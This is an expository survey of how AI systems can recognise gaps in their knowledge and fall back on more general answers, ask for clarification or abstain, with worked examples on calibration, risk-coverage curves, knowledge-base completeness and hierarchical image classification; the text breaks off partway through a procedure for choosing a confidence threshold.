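# Knowledge hierarchies and the limits of machine knowledge: can an AI system know when to ask for data or human help?

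## What does it mean for a machine to know where its knowledge ends?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system relies on what its developers stored in it or what it learned from examples, and that knowledge always has gaps. Researchers working on knowledge bases, image classifiers and language models have asked whether a system can detect a gap when it reaches one, and whether it can then do better than guess. One proposal is to arrange knowledge from specific to general. A system that lacks a detail could then fall back on a broader statement it can support or, if it finds none, seek help.

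Suppose a user asks an AI system for Einstein's date of birth. The system could give the full date, 14 March 1879. If it is uncertain of the full date, it could give a less specific answer (one of coarser granularity) that is better supported, such as the year alone. This is called back-off. The system could also hedge ("probably March 1879"), search an encyclopedia, or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. It could ask the user whether they mean Albert Einstein, the physicist, or Alfred Einstein, the musicologist (a clarification request), or pass the whole question to someone else, such as an archivist (deferral).

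Researchers distinguish these responses in different ways. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats abstention as a spectrum from expressing uncertainty to outright refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists hedging, omitting details and asking questions as distinct ways to signal uncertainty. It also contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is more likely to be true because it covers more dates. From here on, abstention means only declining to answer or act.

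### Why an answer may be missing

The simplest cause is that the system never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example, because nothing else about a person determines the date, so a system that has not seen it in its data cannot work it out. Some people's birthdays appear in thousands of documents, others only in a single obituary. More data fixes this kind of ignorance. Developers can add the missing document to the training data, the system can look up the date, or a person who knows it can supply it.

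A question can also leave out information needed to answer it. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point to a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has different answers in different countries. They argue that no amount of training removes this uncertainty, because the user left something out. A clarification removes it, as long as the user knows the missing detail. If a user asks about "Einstein" without saying which one, an expert on the Einstein family can't resolve the question, because only the user can say who they meant.

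Tang and colleagues point out that a gap in a system's knowledge can hide an ambiguity in the question. If a system knows only the 2016 *Jungle Book* film, nothing in its knowledge suggests that the user could mean another one. It may then answer confidently where a system that knew both films would ask which one the user meant.

The remaining cause is an unfamiliar kind of input. Imagine a program that learned to read birth dates from modern registers and then receives a French register from the 1790s, dated in the Republican calendar, with months such as Ventôse. None of the months it learned is correct, but it will pick one of them anyway unless its designers provided for this. Novelty detection means recognising that an input belongs to no category the system learned. More modern registers would not help here, but a historian can read the entry at once, and developers can later collect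 and label examples of Republican dates.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce, and proves the difference in an extreme case. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, a single hidden bit fixes every label. A system that must predict a label in the second region starts with one bit of uncertainty. More examples from the first region never reduce that uncertainty, but one example from the second region removes it entirely.

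All of these causes involve information that exists in a document, in the user's head or in an expert's. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty epistemic, and contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Before someone rolls a fair die, no document or expert can supply the result, so a forecaster can do no better than give each face a probability of one in six.

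The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the die example suggests. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a die roll is also a physical process, so its randomness partly reflects what the observer has not measured. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) likewise treats the distinction as dependent on the setting, because a change in the available information can turn one kind into the other. For example, Kirchhof and colleagues observe that the uncertainty left by an unclear question is irreducible if a chatbot must reply at once, but reducible if it can ask something first.

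Formal definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities: it always lands heads, or it always lands tails. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, which puts the learner's uncertainty at its maximum. Another measures it by how many hypotheses remain, which puts it close to zero because only two are left. For a system deciding what to do next, how to reduce uncertainty matters more than what to call it. Here, epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which further data, including a user's reply, could reduce.

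### Knowledge hierarchies

A knowledge hierarchy, or taxonomy, places each specific concept under a more general one. Every Labrador is a dog, and every dog is a mammal. Dates nest in the same way: 14 March 1879 lies within March 1879, which lies within 1879. A general answer is therefore always at least as probable as a specific one that falls under it. Suppose a system is asked when Einstein was born, and it assigns a probability of 40% to 14 March 1879 and another 50% to other days in that year. It can't give an exact date with much confidence, but it assigns 90% to the year, so it can back off to "1879", though this answer is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. The hierarchy helps here because only a detail is missing. It helps much less if the user hasn't said which of two Einsteins they mean, because the two men have different birth years and an answer broad enough to cover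 both would tell the user little.

### Measuring whether confidence means anything

A confidence score is a system's numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compares three common sources of these scores in language models: the probability the model assigns to its answer, a figure the model states in words, and the agreement among several answers to the same question.

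A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, use the example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

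A system can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users find its mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Users can't tell from its confidence scores which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same score.

This system lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

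Discrimination becomes useful once the system can abstain. The designer sets a threshold, and the system answers only when its confidence reaches it. Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage = answers given ÷ questions received
- Selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

If a system can fall back on less specific answers, researchers can also measure coverage as the share of information it retains, so "1879" counts for more than no answer but less than the full date. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores track accuracy, lowers selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. To find the area under the curve, researchers rank the answers by confidence and compute the error rate for the top answer alone, then for the top two, and so on down to the full set. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*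 (2021) explains, the area is the average of those error rates, so a smaller area is better.

Three imaginary systems show that a system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. All three give the same answers to the same 100 questions, 60 right and 40 wrong, and differ only in their confidence scores.

| System | Confidence scores | Calibrated? | AUROC | Selective risk at 50% coverage | Area under the curve |
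|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | Yes | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right); 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | Yes | 0.81 | 10% | 0.19 |
| C | 99% on the 60 right answers; 95% on the 40 wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 0% | 0.10 |

System A can reach 50% coverage only by dropping half its questions at random, which leaves its error rate unchanged. System B is equally well calibrated, but a threshold anywhere between 30% and 90% cuts the error rate on the questions it answers from 40% to 10%, leaving the other half to someone else. To calculate System B's AUROC, we compare each of its 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) ÷ 2,400, or 0.81.

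System C has the opposite fault to System A. Its ranking is perfect, but its average confidence is about 97% and its accuracy is 60%. Anyone who trusted the scores and accepted every answer above 90% would accept all 40 errors. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses an example with two answers, one right and one wrong, to reach the same conclusion that neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other.

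System C's fault is easier to repair than System A's. Developers can test System C on held-out questions whose answers they know, learn that 99% means "right" and 95% means "wrong", and relabel the scores. Relabelling cannot separate System A's right answers from its wrong ones, because every answer has the same score and would receive the same new one. More generally, Grimbly notes that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a system which abstains badly usually needs better information about its individual answers, since standard recalibration rarely changes their ranking.

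The shape of the curve is more informative than any single figure. A random ranking gives a flat curve at the overall error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline. When the ranking is perfect, selective risk stays at zero until the system has given all its right answers, then rises. For System C, that point is 60% coverage. At 80% coverage, it has given 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a selective risk of 25%. At full coverage, the risk reaches the overall error rate of 40%.

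Both summary numbers have flaws. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AUROC does not measure the system's overall accuracy. A system that gets one question in ten right could still score 1.0 if it ranks those answers above all the wrong ones. They also argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors. A mistake at the top of the ranking counts in all of the averaged error rates, while a mistake at the bottom counts only in the last. With 100 questions, the top-ranked mistake adds roughly 500 times as much to the area as the bottom-ranked one. Some users may want confident errors to count heavily, but few would choose that ratio. For someone about to deploy a system, the selective risk at the coverage they intend to use is often more informative.

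### Awareness without consciousness

Awareness of limits here means a measurable link between a signal inside the system, the correctness of its answers, and what it does next. Measuring this link does not require assuming that the machine has an inner life. Yona and colleagues use the word "metacognition" for being aware of one's own uncertainty and acting on it. Experimenters can test both parts by checking whether the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, which must be tested for each model and task, and whether the system's behaviour follows the signal.

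The link can break at either point. A system might compute accurate confidence scores but still answer every question. Another might output "I might be mistaken" whenever a question names an obscure person, even one it has plenty of data on. Yona and colleagues warn that training could instil this second habit, so that the model imitates a careful speaker's style but hedges according to the question's wording rather than its own uncertainty.

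Even a good confidence score shows only how uncertain a system is, not why. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes a shopping agent, a language model that carries out purchases on a website. Its confidence may be low because the shop stocks many similar shirts, in which case it should compare them carefully, or because the user typed "find me a shirt" without giving a size or colour, in which case it should ask. A threshold on a single confidence score cannot distinguish these cases. To choose between searching, asking the user and calling an expert, a system needs some signal of what kind of information is missing.

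## Why might organising knowledge from specific to general reveal what is missing?

The case for organising knowledge from specific to general rests on the fact that a general answer is at least as probable as a specific one that falls under it. To see why, let S be a specific statement, such as Einstein's full date of birth, and G a more general one that must be true whenever S is true, such as the month and year. G can then be true in two ways that exclude each other. Either S is true, or S is false and G is true anyway, as it would be if Einstein's birthday fell on another day of the same month. The probabilities of mutually exclusive cases add up:

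P(G) = P(S) + P(G and not S)

Probabilities can't be negative, so P(G) is at least as large as P(S). The last term is the chance that the general answer is right and the specific one is wrong. It measures how much a system lowers its chance of error by giving the general answer instead of the specific one.

A system can use this inequality to find the most precise answer it can support. With a threshold of 80%, for example, it starts with the most specific statement and moves up until it finds one whose probability is high enough. The levels below that point show which detail is missing, because dividing P(S) by P(G) gives the probability of S if G is true. Consider two imaginary systems, both 40% confident in Einstein's full date of birth:

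| Statement | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1879 | 90% | 90% |
| Born in March 1879 | 85% | 42% |
| Born on 14 March 1879 | 40% | 40% |
| March, if the year is right | 94% | 47% |
| The 14th, if the month is right | 47% | 95% |

System D lacks only the day, so it can answer "March 1879" and look for a source that gives the day. System E has the day and year but lacks the month, so it can answer only "1879". A single confidence score of 40% would not distinguish them.

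The inequality holds only where the specific statement implies the general one, as it does with dates, places and kinds of animal. Image classifiers rely on it when they answer "dog" instead of guessing a breed. But researchers also use "hierarchy" to mean stages of reasoning, layers of storage or inferences about other inferences. These hierarchies may also help a system find gaps, but the inequality is no reason to expect that, so each needs its own evidence.

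### Is an unstated fact false or unknown?

Knowledge bases are the oldest setting for the proposal. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes them as sets of statements that link a subject to a value, such as "Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics". Each subject can belong to a class, and classes sit under broader classes. For example, physicists are scientists, and scientists are people. A program that stores only "Marie Curie is a physicist" can therefore work out that she is a person. It can also pass properties down the hierarchy, which is called inheritance. If every person has a date of birth, then Curie has one, so an empty entry for it shows exactly which fact is missing.

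Inheritance is less safe when the general statement has exceptions. Most birds fly, so a program that knows only that an animal is a bird may conclude that it flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the animal is a penguin. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* treats such exceptions as one form of default reasoning, in which a program accepts a conclusion until it has information against it. Pollock's *OSCAR*, which describes a software architecture for intelligent agents, distinguishes two ways to defeat such a conclusion. Suppose an object looks red to an agent. A reliable colleague may say that it isn't red, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Or the agent may learn that the object is under a red light, which removes the reason for thinking it red without showing that it isn't, so the agent should recognise that it doesn't know.

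Moving up the hierarchy is therefore safer than moving down. A penguin is certainly a bird, but "birds fly" only suggests that a particular bird flies. If nobody has recorded that penguins are an exception, the program will wrongly conclude that they fly, with no sign that anything was missing.

A program also needs a rule for statements that it can neither find nor derive. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) contrasts two such rules. The closed-world assumption treats these statements as false, while the open-world assumption treats them as unknown. If an airline's database lists no flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a closed-world program concludes that there isn't one. In another example, a database covers four teachers and three students and records four pairings. Asked who does not teach student B, a closed-world program names the two teachers with no recorded link to B.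 An open-world program names nobody, because a missing pairing might be true but unrecorded. It would need eight negative facts, in addition to the four positive ones, to match the closed-world program's answers for every possible pairing.

The closed-world assumption saves that storage by presuming, as Reiter says, that there are no gaps in the database's knowledge. It also rules out the vaguer answers that back-off depends on. In another of Reiter's examples, a database records that everyone is in one of two cities, but not which city a certain person is in. An open-world program can answer "one or the other". A closed-world program cannot prove that the person is in the first city, so it assumes they aren't, and it does the same for the second. Together, these assumptions contradict the record that everyone is in one of the two. Reiter proves that such contradictions cannot arise in a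 large class of consistent databases, but that class excludes databases with either-or statements like this one.

A fully closed world is implausible for an agent acting in the wider world. Pollock points out that someone choosing a kitten to adopt would have to know everything relevant about every kitten in existence. In a fully open world, a program whose knowledge base holds only positive facts can never answer "no". Razniewski and colleagues give the example of whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen, to which a closed-world program answers "no" and an open-world program answers "unknown".

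### Finding the gaps in a knowledge base

Many systems treat missing facts as false in some cases and unknown in others. One common rule is to assume that if a knowledge base lists at least one value for a property, it lists them all. This works well for birthplaces, since each person has only one. It fails for citizenship in an example from Razniewski and colleagues' survey, where Curie's entry lists Polish citizenship but omits Russian and French, so a program following the rule would wrongly conclude that she was never a French citizen.

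General statements can reveal missing facts. If a knowledge base lists two of Curie's awards and a reliable source gives the total as 37, then 35 are missing, although the total does not show which ones. A person can also certify that a list is complete, such as the list of students Curie advised. The program can then infer that she did not advise anyone else.

The class hierarchy can supply similar evidence without a person's help. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that looks for properties every member of a class must have. For marriage, the method computes the share of women in the knowledge base with a recorded spouse, then the share for narrower groups such as actresses and royal consorts. The share is much higher among royal consorts, so having a spouse can't be a property of all women. If a property's share stays stable across subclasses, the method treats the property as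 obligatory and any member without it as incomplete. On YAGO and Wikidata, about 80% of the properties it marked as obligatory really were (precision), and it found about 40% of all obligatory properties (recall). The method assumes that the recorded facts are a random sample of the true ones, which is doubtful where contributors write mostly about famous people.

People instead rely on how much they would expect to know. One man, when asked whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon, was sure he hadn't because he would have remembered it. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested this reasoning on 14 students, who rated how likely various events were on a scale from −5 to +5. In one scenario, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students judged whether she had ever seen a robin. Across all the scenarios, the average rating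 was 1.26 when the students knew nothing about the character's memory of the event, and −0.78 when they learned that the character didn't remember it. When the character didn't remember, the average was −1.46 for experts on the subject and −0.10 for novices.

The students treated not knowing something as evidence that it was false mainly where they expected knowledge to be thorough. It is less clear how people judge the thoroughness of their own knowledge, though a second experiment ruled out the idea that they go by the number of similar facts they can recall. Both experiments measured whether people make the inference, not how often it is correct.

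Some knowledge-base methods apply a similar idea. One assumes that entries are complete for anyone with a long Wikipedia page. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is usually correct for those people but misses many other complete entries. A combined method adds clues, such as whether the number of values has stopped changing between editions, and learns from examples that people have checked. It scored between 90% and 100% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, for nine of the ten properties tested. The exception was marriage, where it was still hard to predict whether the records left out a spouse.

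These methods estimate incompleteness from patterns. Proving ignorance by logic is harder, because a program must show that no chain of reasoning leads from what it has stored to the statement. *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference* argues that this can be arbitrarily difficult or even impossible, whereas people sense what they know almost at once. *Circumscriptive Ignorance* (Konolige, 1982) makes the problem more manageable by formalising one kind of inference, which starts from the premise that an agent has only limited information, resources or strategies.

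### Augur: a hierarchy that checks its own concepts

*Perceptually Grounded Self-Diagnosis and Self-Repair of Domain Knowledge* (Jones and Goel, 2011) describes Augur, a system that instead checks its knowledge against the world. Augur is designed for classification problems that divide into smaller ones. In the main example, the strategy game FreeCiv, players must decide where to build cities, and Augur predicts whether a city on a given site will produce poor, moderate or good resources. The bottom level of its hierarchy contains facts that it can observe before the city exists, such as the terrain. The levels above contain intermediate concepts, such as future population growth, each predicted from the level below. The final prediction is at the top.

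In this hierarchy, rapid population growth is evidence of good production but does not guarantee it, so the hierarchy is not a taxonomy and the probability inequality doesn't apply. Instead, the program locates the fault using a test attached to each concept. Jones and Goel call this test an empirical verification procedure, a sequence of actions and observations that establishes what the concept's value should have been. In FreeCiv, the program can look up the city's actual growth later in the game.

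When a final prediction turns out to be wrong, Augur works down from the top:

1. It runs the tests for the concepts directly below the one that failed.
2. If all of those concepts had the right values, the fault lies in how the failed concept combined them, and Augur adjusts that concept.
3. If any of them had a wrong value, Augur repeats the procedure from there.

Over 175 games, Augur's error rate fell by 24% in one version of the task and 29% in another. A flat learner, which made its final prediction directly from the observable facts, got 4% worse in the first version and 7% better in the second. After 525 games it had improved by only 1% and 10%. Augur's error rate also fell by 23.4% between the earlier and later examples when it predicted whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall the next month.

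Results on American football scores were weaker. Augur essentially failed to learn when each concept used a simple lookup table. When each concept used a method that compares cases to similar past ones, Augur started slowly but then matched or beat a flat learner of the same type. Jones and Goel report separate experiments where hierarchies beat flat learners even without the tests and did best with them, so the tests add to the benefit of the structure.

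Augur shows that a machine can trace an error to a particular piece of its own knowledge. But the diagnosis starts only after the outcome has revealed a mistake, so Augur doesn't warn a player who is still choosing a site. It also depends on people, since Jones and Goel designed the concepts, the links between them and the tests by hand.

### Overhypotheses: general knowledge that shows what one example is worth

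Hierarchical Bayesian models can learn their general knowledge from data. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, build on an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose someone draws marbles from many bags and finds that each bag contains only one colour, some all black and others all white. If they then draw one black marble from a new bag, they can be fairly sure that the rest of its marbles are black. They have learned that each bag is uniform in colour. This is an overhypothesis, a general belief about which specific hypotheses are likely to be true.

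In the model, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. A higher level describes the whole collection with two numbers: β, the average proportion of black across bags, and α, which is small if each bag tends to be a single colour and large if the bags have similar mixtures. The model infers both from the bags it has seen. For given values of α and β, after one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

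(1 + αβ) ÷ (1 + α)

Suppose half of all marbles are black, so β is 0.5. If the bags are nearly uniform, with α at 0.1, the formula gives 1.05 ÷ 1.1, or about 95%. If the bags are well mixed, with α at 10, it gives 6 ÷ 11, or about 55%.

Before the first draw, the prediction is 50% in both cases. A system that reported only this figure would appear equally uncertain about both kinds of bag. The higher level shows that drawing one marble would make the next prediction almost certain for a uniform bag but barely change it for a mixed one. General knowledge can reveal both that a detail is missing and how much of it a single observation would supply. Kemp and colleagues apply the same kind of model to word learning. Children who have learned that objects with the same name usually have the same shape can extend a new noun to other objects after seeing one example.

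The benefit depends on the new case resembling the old ones. If the next bag comes from a different supplier that sells mixed marbles, the model will still be about 95% confident after one draw. It cannot represent a second supplier unless its designers include one.

### Proposals for self-monitoring architectures

*Thrill-K Architecture* (Singer, Bach and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system built around three layers of knowledge. A neural network holds knowledge for immediate use, a structured knowledge base holds facts that take longer to retrieve, and outside sources such as document collections hold the rest. In the paper's example, the system answers from the network unless it detects uncertainty or low confidence, in which case it turns to the knowledge base. If the knowledge isn't there either, it searches the outside sources.

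Thrill-K's layers are ordered from fast to slow, not from specific to general. This is a sensible order for seeking missing information, but the system must first notice that something is missing. Singer and colleagues do not specify how it would detect low confidence, and they report no experiment. If the network gives a wrong answer confidently, the system could fail to look up the correct fact even when it is in the knowledge base.

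Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, offers a more direct account of self-monitoring. It models perception and action as attempts to reduce the mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it senses. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with three levels. The lowest level infers the state of the world and selects actions. The middle level uses those inferences as data and adjusts attention, for example by giving less weight to an unreliable sense. The top level tracks where attention is directed. The paper proposes an AI system with this structure that would monitor its own uncertainty and use a language model to explain its reasoning in ordinary words.

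They did not build or test the system. As proof of concept, they cite earlier work, including a 2019 model by Smith and colleagues that could report its own emotional states. That work supports the claim that a model can report its internal states, but it does not establish that such reports would separate right answers from wrong ones in a large system. The middle level receives information about the world only through the estimates below it, so it could inherit their errors. The language model could also produce a fluent explanation that does not match the inferences behind the decision.

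### Where the argument can fail

A hierarchy can't correct bad probabilities. Suppose a system asked for Albert Einstein's date of birth confuses him with Alfred Einstein, who was born on 30 December 1880. It might give that date a probability of 60%, December 1880 80% and the year 1880 95%. These figures satisfy the inequality, because each general answer is at least as probable as the more specific one, but all three answers are wrong, and backing off only raises the system's confidence. A system that estimates each level separately may even violate the inequality.

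An empty entry shows a gap only if a definite answer belongs in it, so the categories must also have clear boundaries. Razniewski and colleagues ask whether everyone with a doctorate is a scientist, and whether a count of a country's islands should include islets and rocks. Until someone settles such questions, there is no fact about how many entries are missing. Some properties have the same problem. Einstein played the violin, but a complete list of his hobbies might or might not include going for walks.

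Missing branches are harder to notice than empty entries. Jones and Goel tested this by removing parts of Augur's hierarchy in an artificial task. When they removed single intermediate concepts but kept all the inputs, Augur learned more slowly but still came close to zero errors. When they removed whole branches, including the inputs beneath them, it could no longer learn the task fully. Augur's diagnostic procedure has no category for a missing branch. If every remaining concept passes its test, the procedure attributes the error to the concept above them and adjusts it, even though the error comes from information missing from the hierarchy. Image classifiers have a similar problem when an input fits none of their categories.

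Evidence from outside the hierarchy can sometimes reveal that entries are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Razniewski and colleagues describe a related method for Wikidata that treats each contributor's edit as a catch from the real world. If many entities appear only once in a set of recent edits, there are probably many more that nobody has added. Suppose a class has 100 entries, and recent edits mention 50 of them, including 10 that are mentioned only once. Dividing 100 by 1 − 10/50 gives an estimate of 125 members, which means an estimated 25 are missing. In tests, estimates of this kind converged on the true number for five of eight classes.

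Despite these limits, supporters of structured knowledge can argue that explicit structure at least gives people something to inspect. An expert who sees "30 December 1880" under the wrong Einstein can spot the confusion, whereas a 40% confidence score gives them nothing to correct. Albarracin and colleagues make a similar case for models whose parts have explicit labels, because an auditor can see what each part contributes to a decision. Even Augur's blind spot leaves some evidence, since Jones and Goel suggest that a concept that keeps changing its answer without settling may be a sign that the structure around it is wrong.

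Inspection requires someone who knows what should be there or a test that can detect what is missing, and both take a lot of work in a large system. Checking only some of the concepts still helps. When Jones and Goel removed the tests from more and more of a hierarchy's concepts, its performance declined gradually, so developers can start with the concepts that are easiest to verify.

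## How does a classifier fall back on a more general answer?

An image classifier assigns a probability to each category it has learned and normally returns the most probable one, however low that probability is. With a taxonomy, it can return a broader category instead, and developers can add this ability to an existing classifier without retraining it. Suppose a small classifier knows four kinds of animal. Its taxonomy places two of them under "retriever", three under "dog" and all four under "mammal". Given a blurry photograph, it proceeds as follows:

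1. It computes a probability for each specific class: Labrador 0.46, golden retriever 0.38, beagle 0.08 and cat 0.08.
2. It adds these up the tree. Retriever gets 0.46 + 0.38 = 0.84, dog gets 0.84 + 0.08 = 0.92, and mammal gets 0.92 + 0.08 = 1.00.
3. It returns the most specific category whose probability reaches a threshold that the designer has chosen.

| Threshold | Answer | Probability of the answer |
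|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Retriever | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | Dog | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | Mammal | 1.00 |

An ordinary classifier would answer "Labrador" with 46% confidence. A classifier that could only give a fully specific answer or abstain would abstain at all three thresholds, despite good evidence that the animal is a dog. "Mammal" is the root of this tree, the category that contains all the others, so answering "mammal" amounts to abstaining.

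The addition is valid because the specific classes exclude each other. It also guarantees that a category is at least as probable as any category beneath it, which back-off requires. Some classifiers work from the top down. They estimate the probability of "dog", then of "retriever" if the animal is a dog, then of "Labrador" if it is a retriever, and multiply the three to get the overall probability of "Labrador".

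### Choosing how much detail to give up

*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause et al., 2012) introduced this trade-off between accuracy and detail to large-scale image recognition. The best classifier for 10,000 categories was then right only 16.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues count an answer as accurate if it names the true class or any category above it. By that measure, a classifier that labeled everything an "entity" would always be right but would give users no information. They therefore looked for the classifier that gives the most information while meeting an accuracy target.

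They measure information in bits, using the number of specific classes that an answer rules out:

Information gain = log₂(all specific classes ÷ specific classes under the answer)

In the dog example, "Labrador" narrows four classes to one and is worth 2 bits. "Retriever" is worth 1 bit, "dog" 0.42 and "mammal" nothing. A wrong answer earns nothing. To balance information against accuracy, their algorithm, called DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search), adds a bonus λ to the value of every correct answer and picks the category with the highest score:

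Score = (information gain + λ) × probability

| Answer | Probability | Information gain | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 0.46 | 2.00 | **0.92** | 1.38 | 3.68 |
| Retriever | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | **1.68** | 5.88 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.30 | 5.90 |
| Mammal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | **6.00** |

As λ grows, being right matters more relative to being specific, so the answers move towards the root. Accuracy never falls as λ rises, so DARTS can find the right value by binary search. It first tries λ = 0 and stops if the classifier already meets the target accuracy. Otherwise it tries the midpoint of a range, measures accuracy on held-out images, discards the half that cannot contain the solution, and repeats.

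The search can fail if accuracy jumps past the target. *On Nearly Infallible Large Scale Visual Classification* (2012), an early draft of the paper, gives an example with two classes. The classifier assigns the first class a probability of 0.6 on half the images and 0.4 on the other half. When λ is below 1.5, it always names a specific class and is 60% accurate. When λ is 1.5 or higher, it always answers with the root and is 100% accurate, so no value of λ gives 90% accuracy. Deng and colleagues prove that DARTS finds the best classifier when the probabilities vary continuously from image to image, which they consider normal in practice.

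DARTS can also skip levels. In the dog example, it switches from "retriever" to "mammal" at λ = 5.25 and never answers "dog", because ruling out only cats is worth so little. A threshold of 0.90 does produce "dog".

Deng and colleagues tested DARTS on ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs whose categories come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. With 1,000 specific classes, an ordinary classifier was 41.5% accurate. DARTS was 70.5% accurate even with no accuracy target, and it also gave slightly more correct information. With a target of 90%, DARTS named a specific class for 28% of images, an intermediate category for 55% and the root for 17%. With 7,404 specific classes and the same target, the figures were 19%, 64% and 17%.

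### Hierarchical selective classification

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) connects this approach to the risk-coverage curve. In one example, a classifier looks at a brain scan and assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. A system that could only name a specific tumour type or abstain would reject the scan, but one with a hierarchy could report a malignant tumour with 99% confidence, which is enough to alert a doctor.

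Their hierarchical risk is the share of answers that are neither the true class nor a category above it. Their hierarchical coverage measures how specific the answers are:

Coverage of an answer = 1 − log(specific classes under the answer) ÷ log(all specific classes)

"Labrador" has a coverage of 1, "retriever" 0.5, "dog" 0.21 and "mammal" 0. These values are Deng and colleagues' information gains divided by the maximum of 2 bits, except that coverage includes wrong answers as well as right ones. If the tree has only a root and specific classes, the formula reduces to ordinary coverage. One large image classifier had a risk of 13% when it always named a specific class. A threshold of 0.77 cut the risk to 4% and kept 80% of the coverage.

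The threshold alone does not determine the answer, because a classifier can search the tree in different ways. Goren and colleagues call these methods inference rules and compare three main ones:

- **Selective** returns the most probable specific class if it reaches the threshold, and otherwise the root.
- **Max-Coverage** returns the most specific category anywhere in the tree that reaches the threshold.
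- **Climbing** starts at the most probable specific class and moves up until it reaches the threshold.

Max-Coverage and Climbing agree on the dog example but not always. Suppose another photograph scores 0.30 for cat, 0.25 for Labrador, 0.25 for golden retriever and 0.20 for beagle, so "dog" has a total of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.28, both methods return "cat". At 0.60, Max-Coverage returns "dog", while Climbing starts from "cat" and goes up to "mammal". If the animal really is a cat, raising the threshold turns Max-Coverage's right answer into a wrong one. This can't happen with Climbing, because as the threshold rises, each answer contains the previous one. Valmadre (2022) notes in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* that at thresholds of 0.5 or more, all the categories that qualify lie on a single path from the root. Max-Coverage is therefore safe from such reversals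 in that range.

Goren and colleagues applied the rules to 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. Compared with Selective, Climbing reduced the area under the hierarchical risk-coverage curve by 15% on average, and Max-Coverage reduced it by 7%. On six classifiers of plant and animal species, the reductions were 24% and 10%.

Part of Climbing's lead on ImageNet comes from temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In their main comparison, Goren and colleagues applied it only to Climbing. When they applied it to all three rules, the reductions were 12.5% for Climbing and 11.1% for Max-Coverage. The hierarchy still clearly helps, but the choice between these two rules matters much less than it did in the main comparison.

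### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold of 0.95 gives 95% accuracy only if the probabilities are reliable. Goren and colleagues instead choose the threshold from labelled images that the classifier has not seen, known as a calibration set:

1. For each image, find the lowest threshold that would have made the answer correct.
2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
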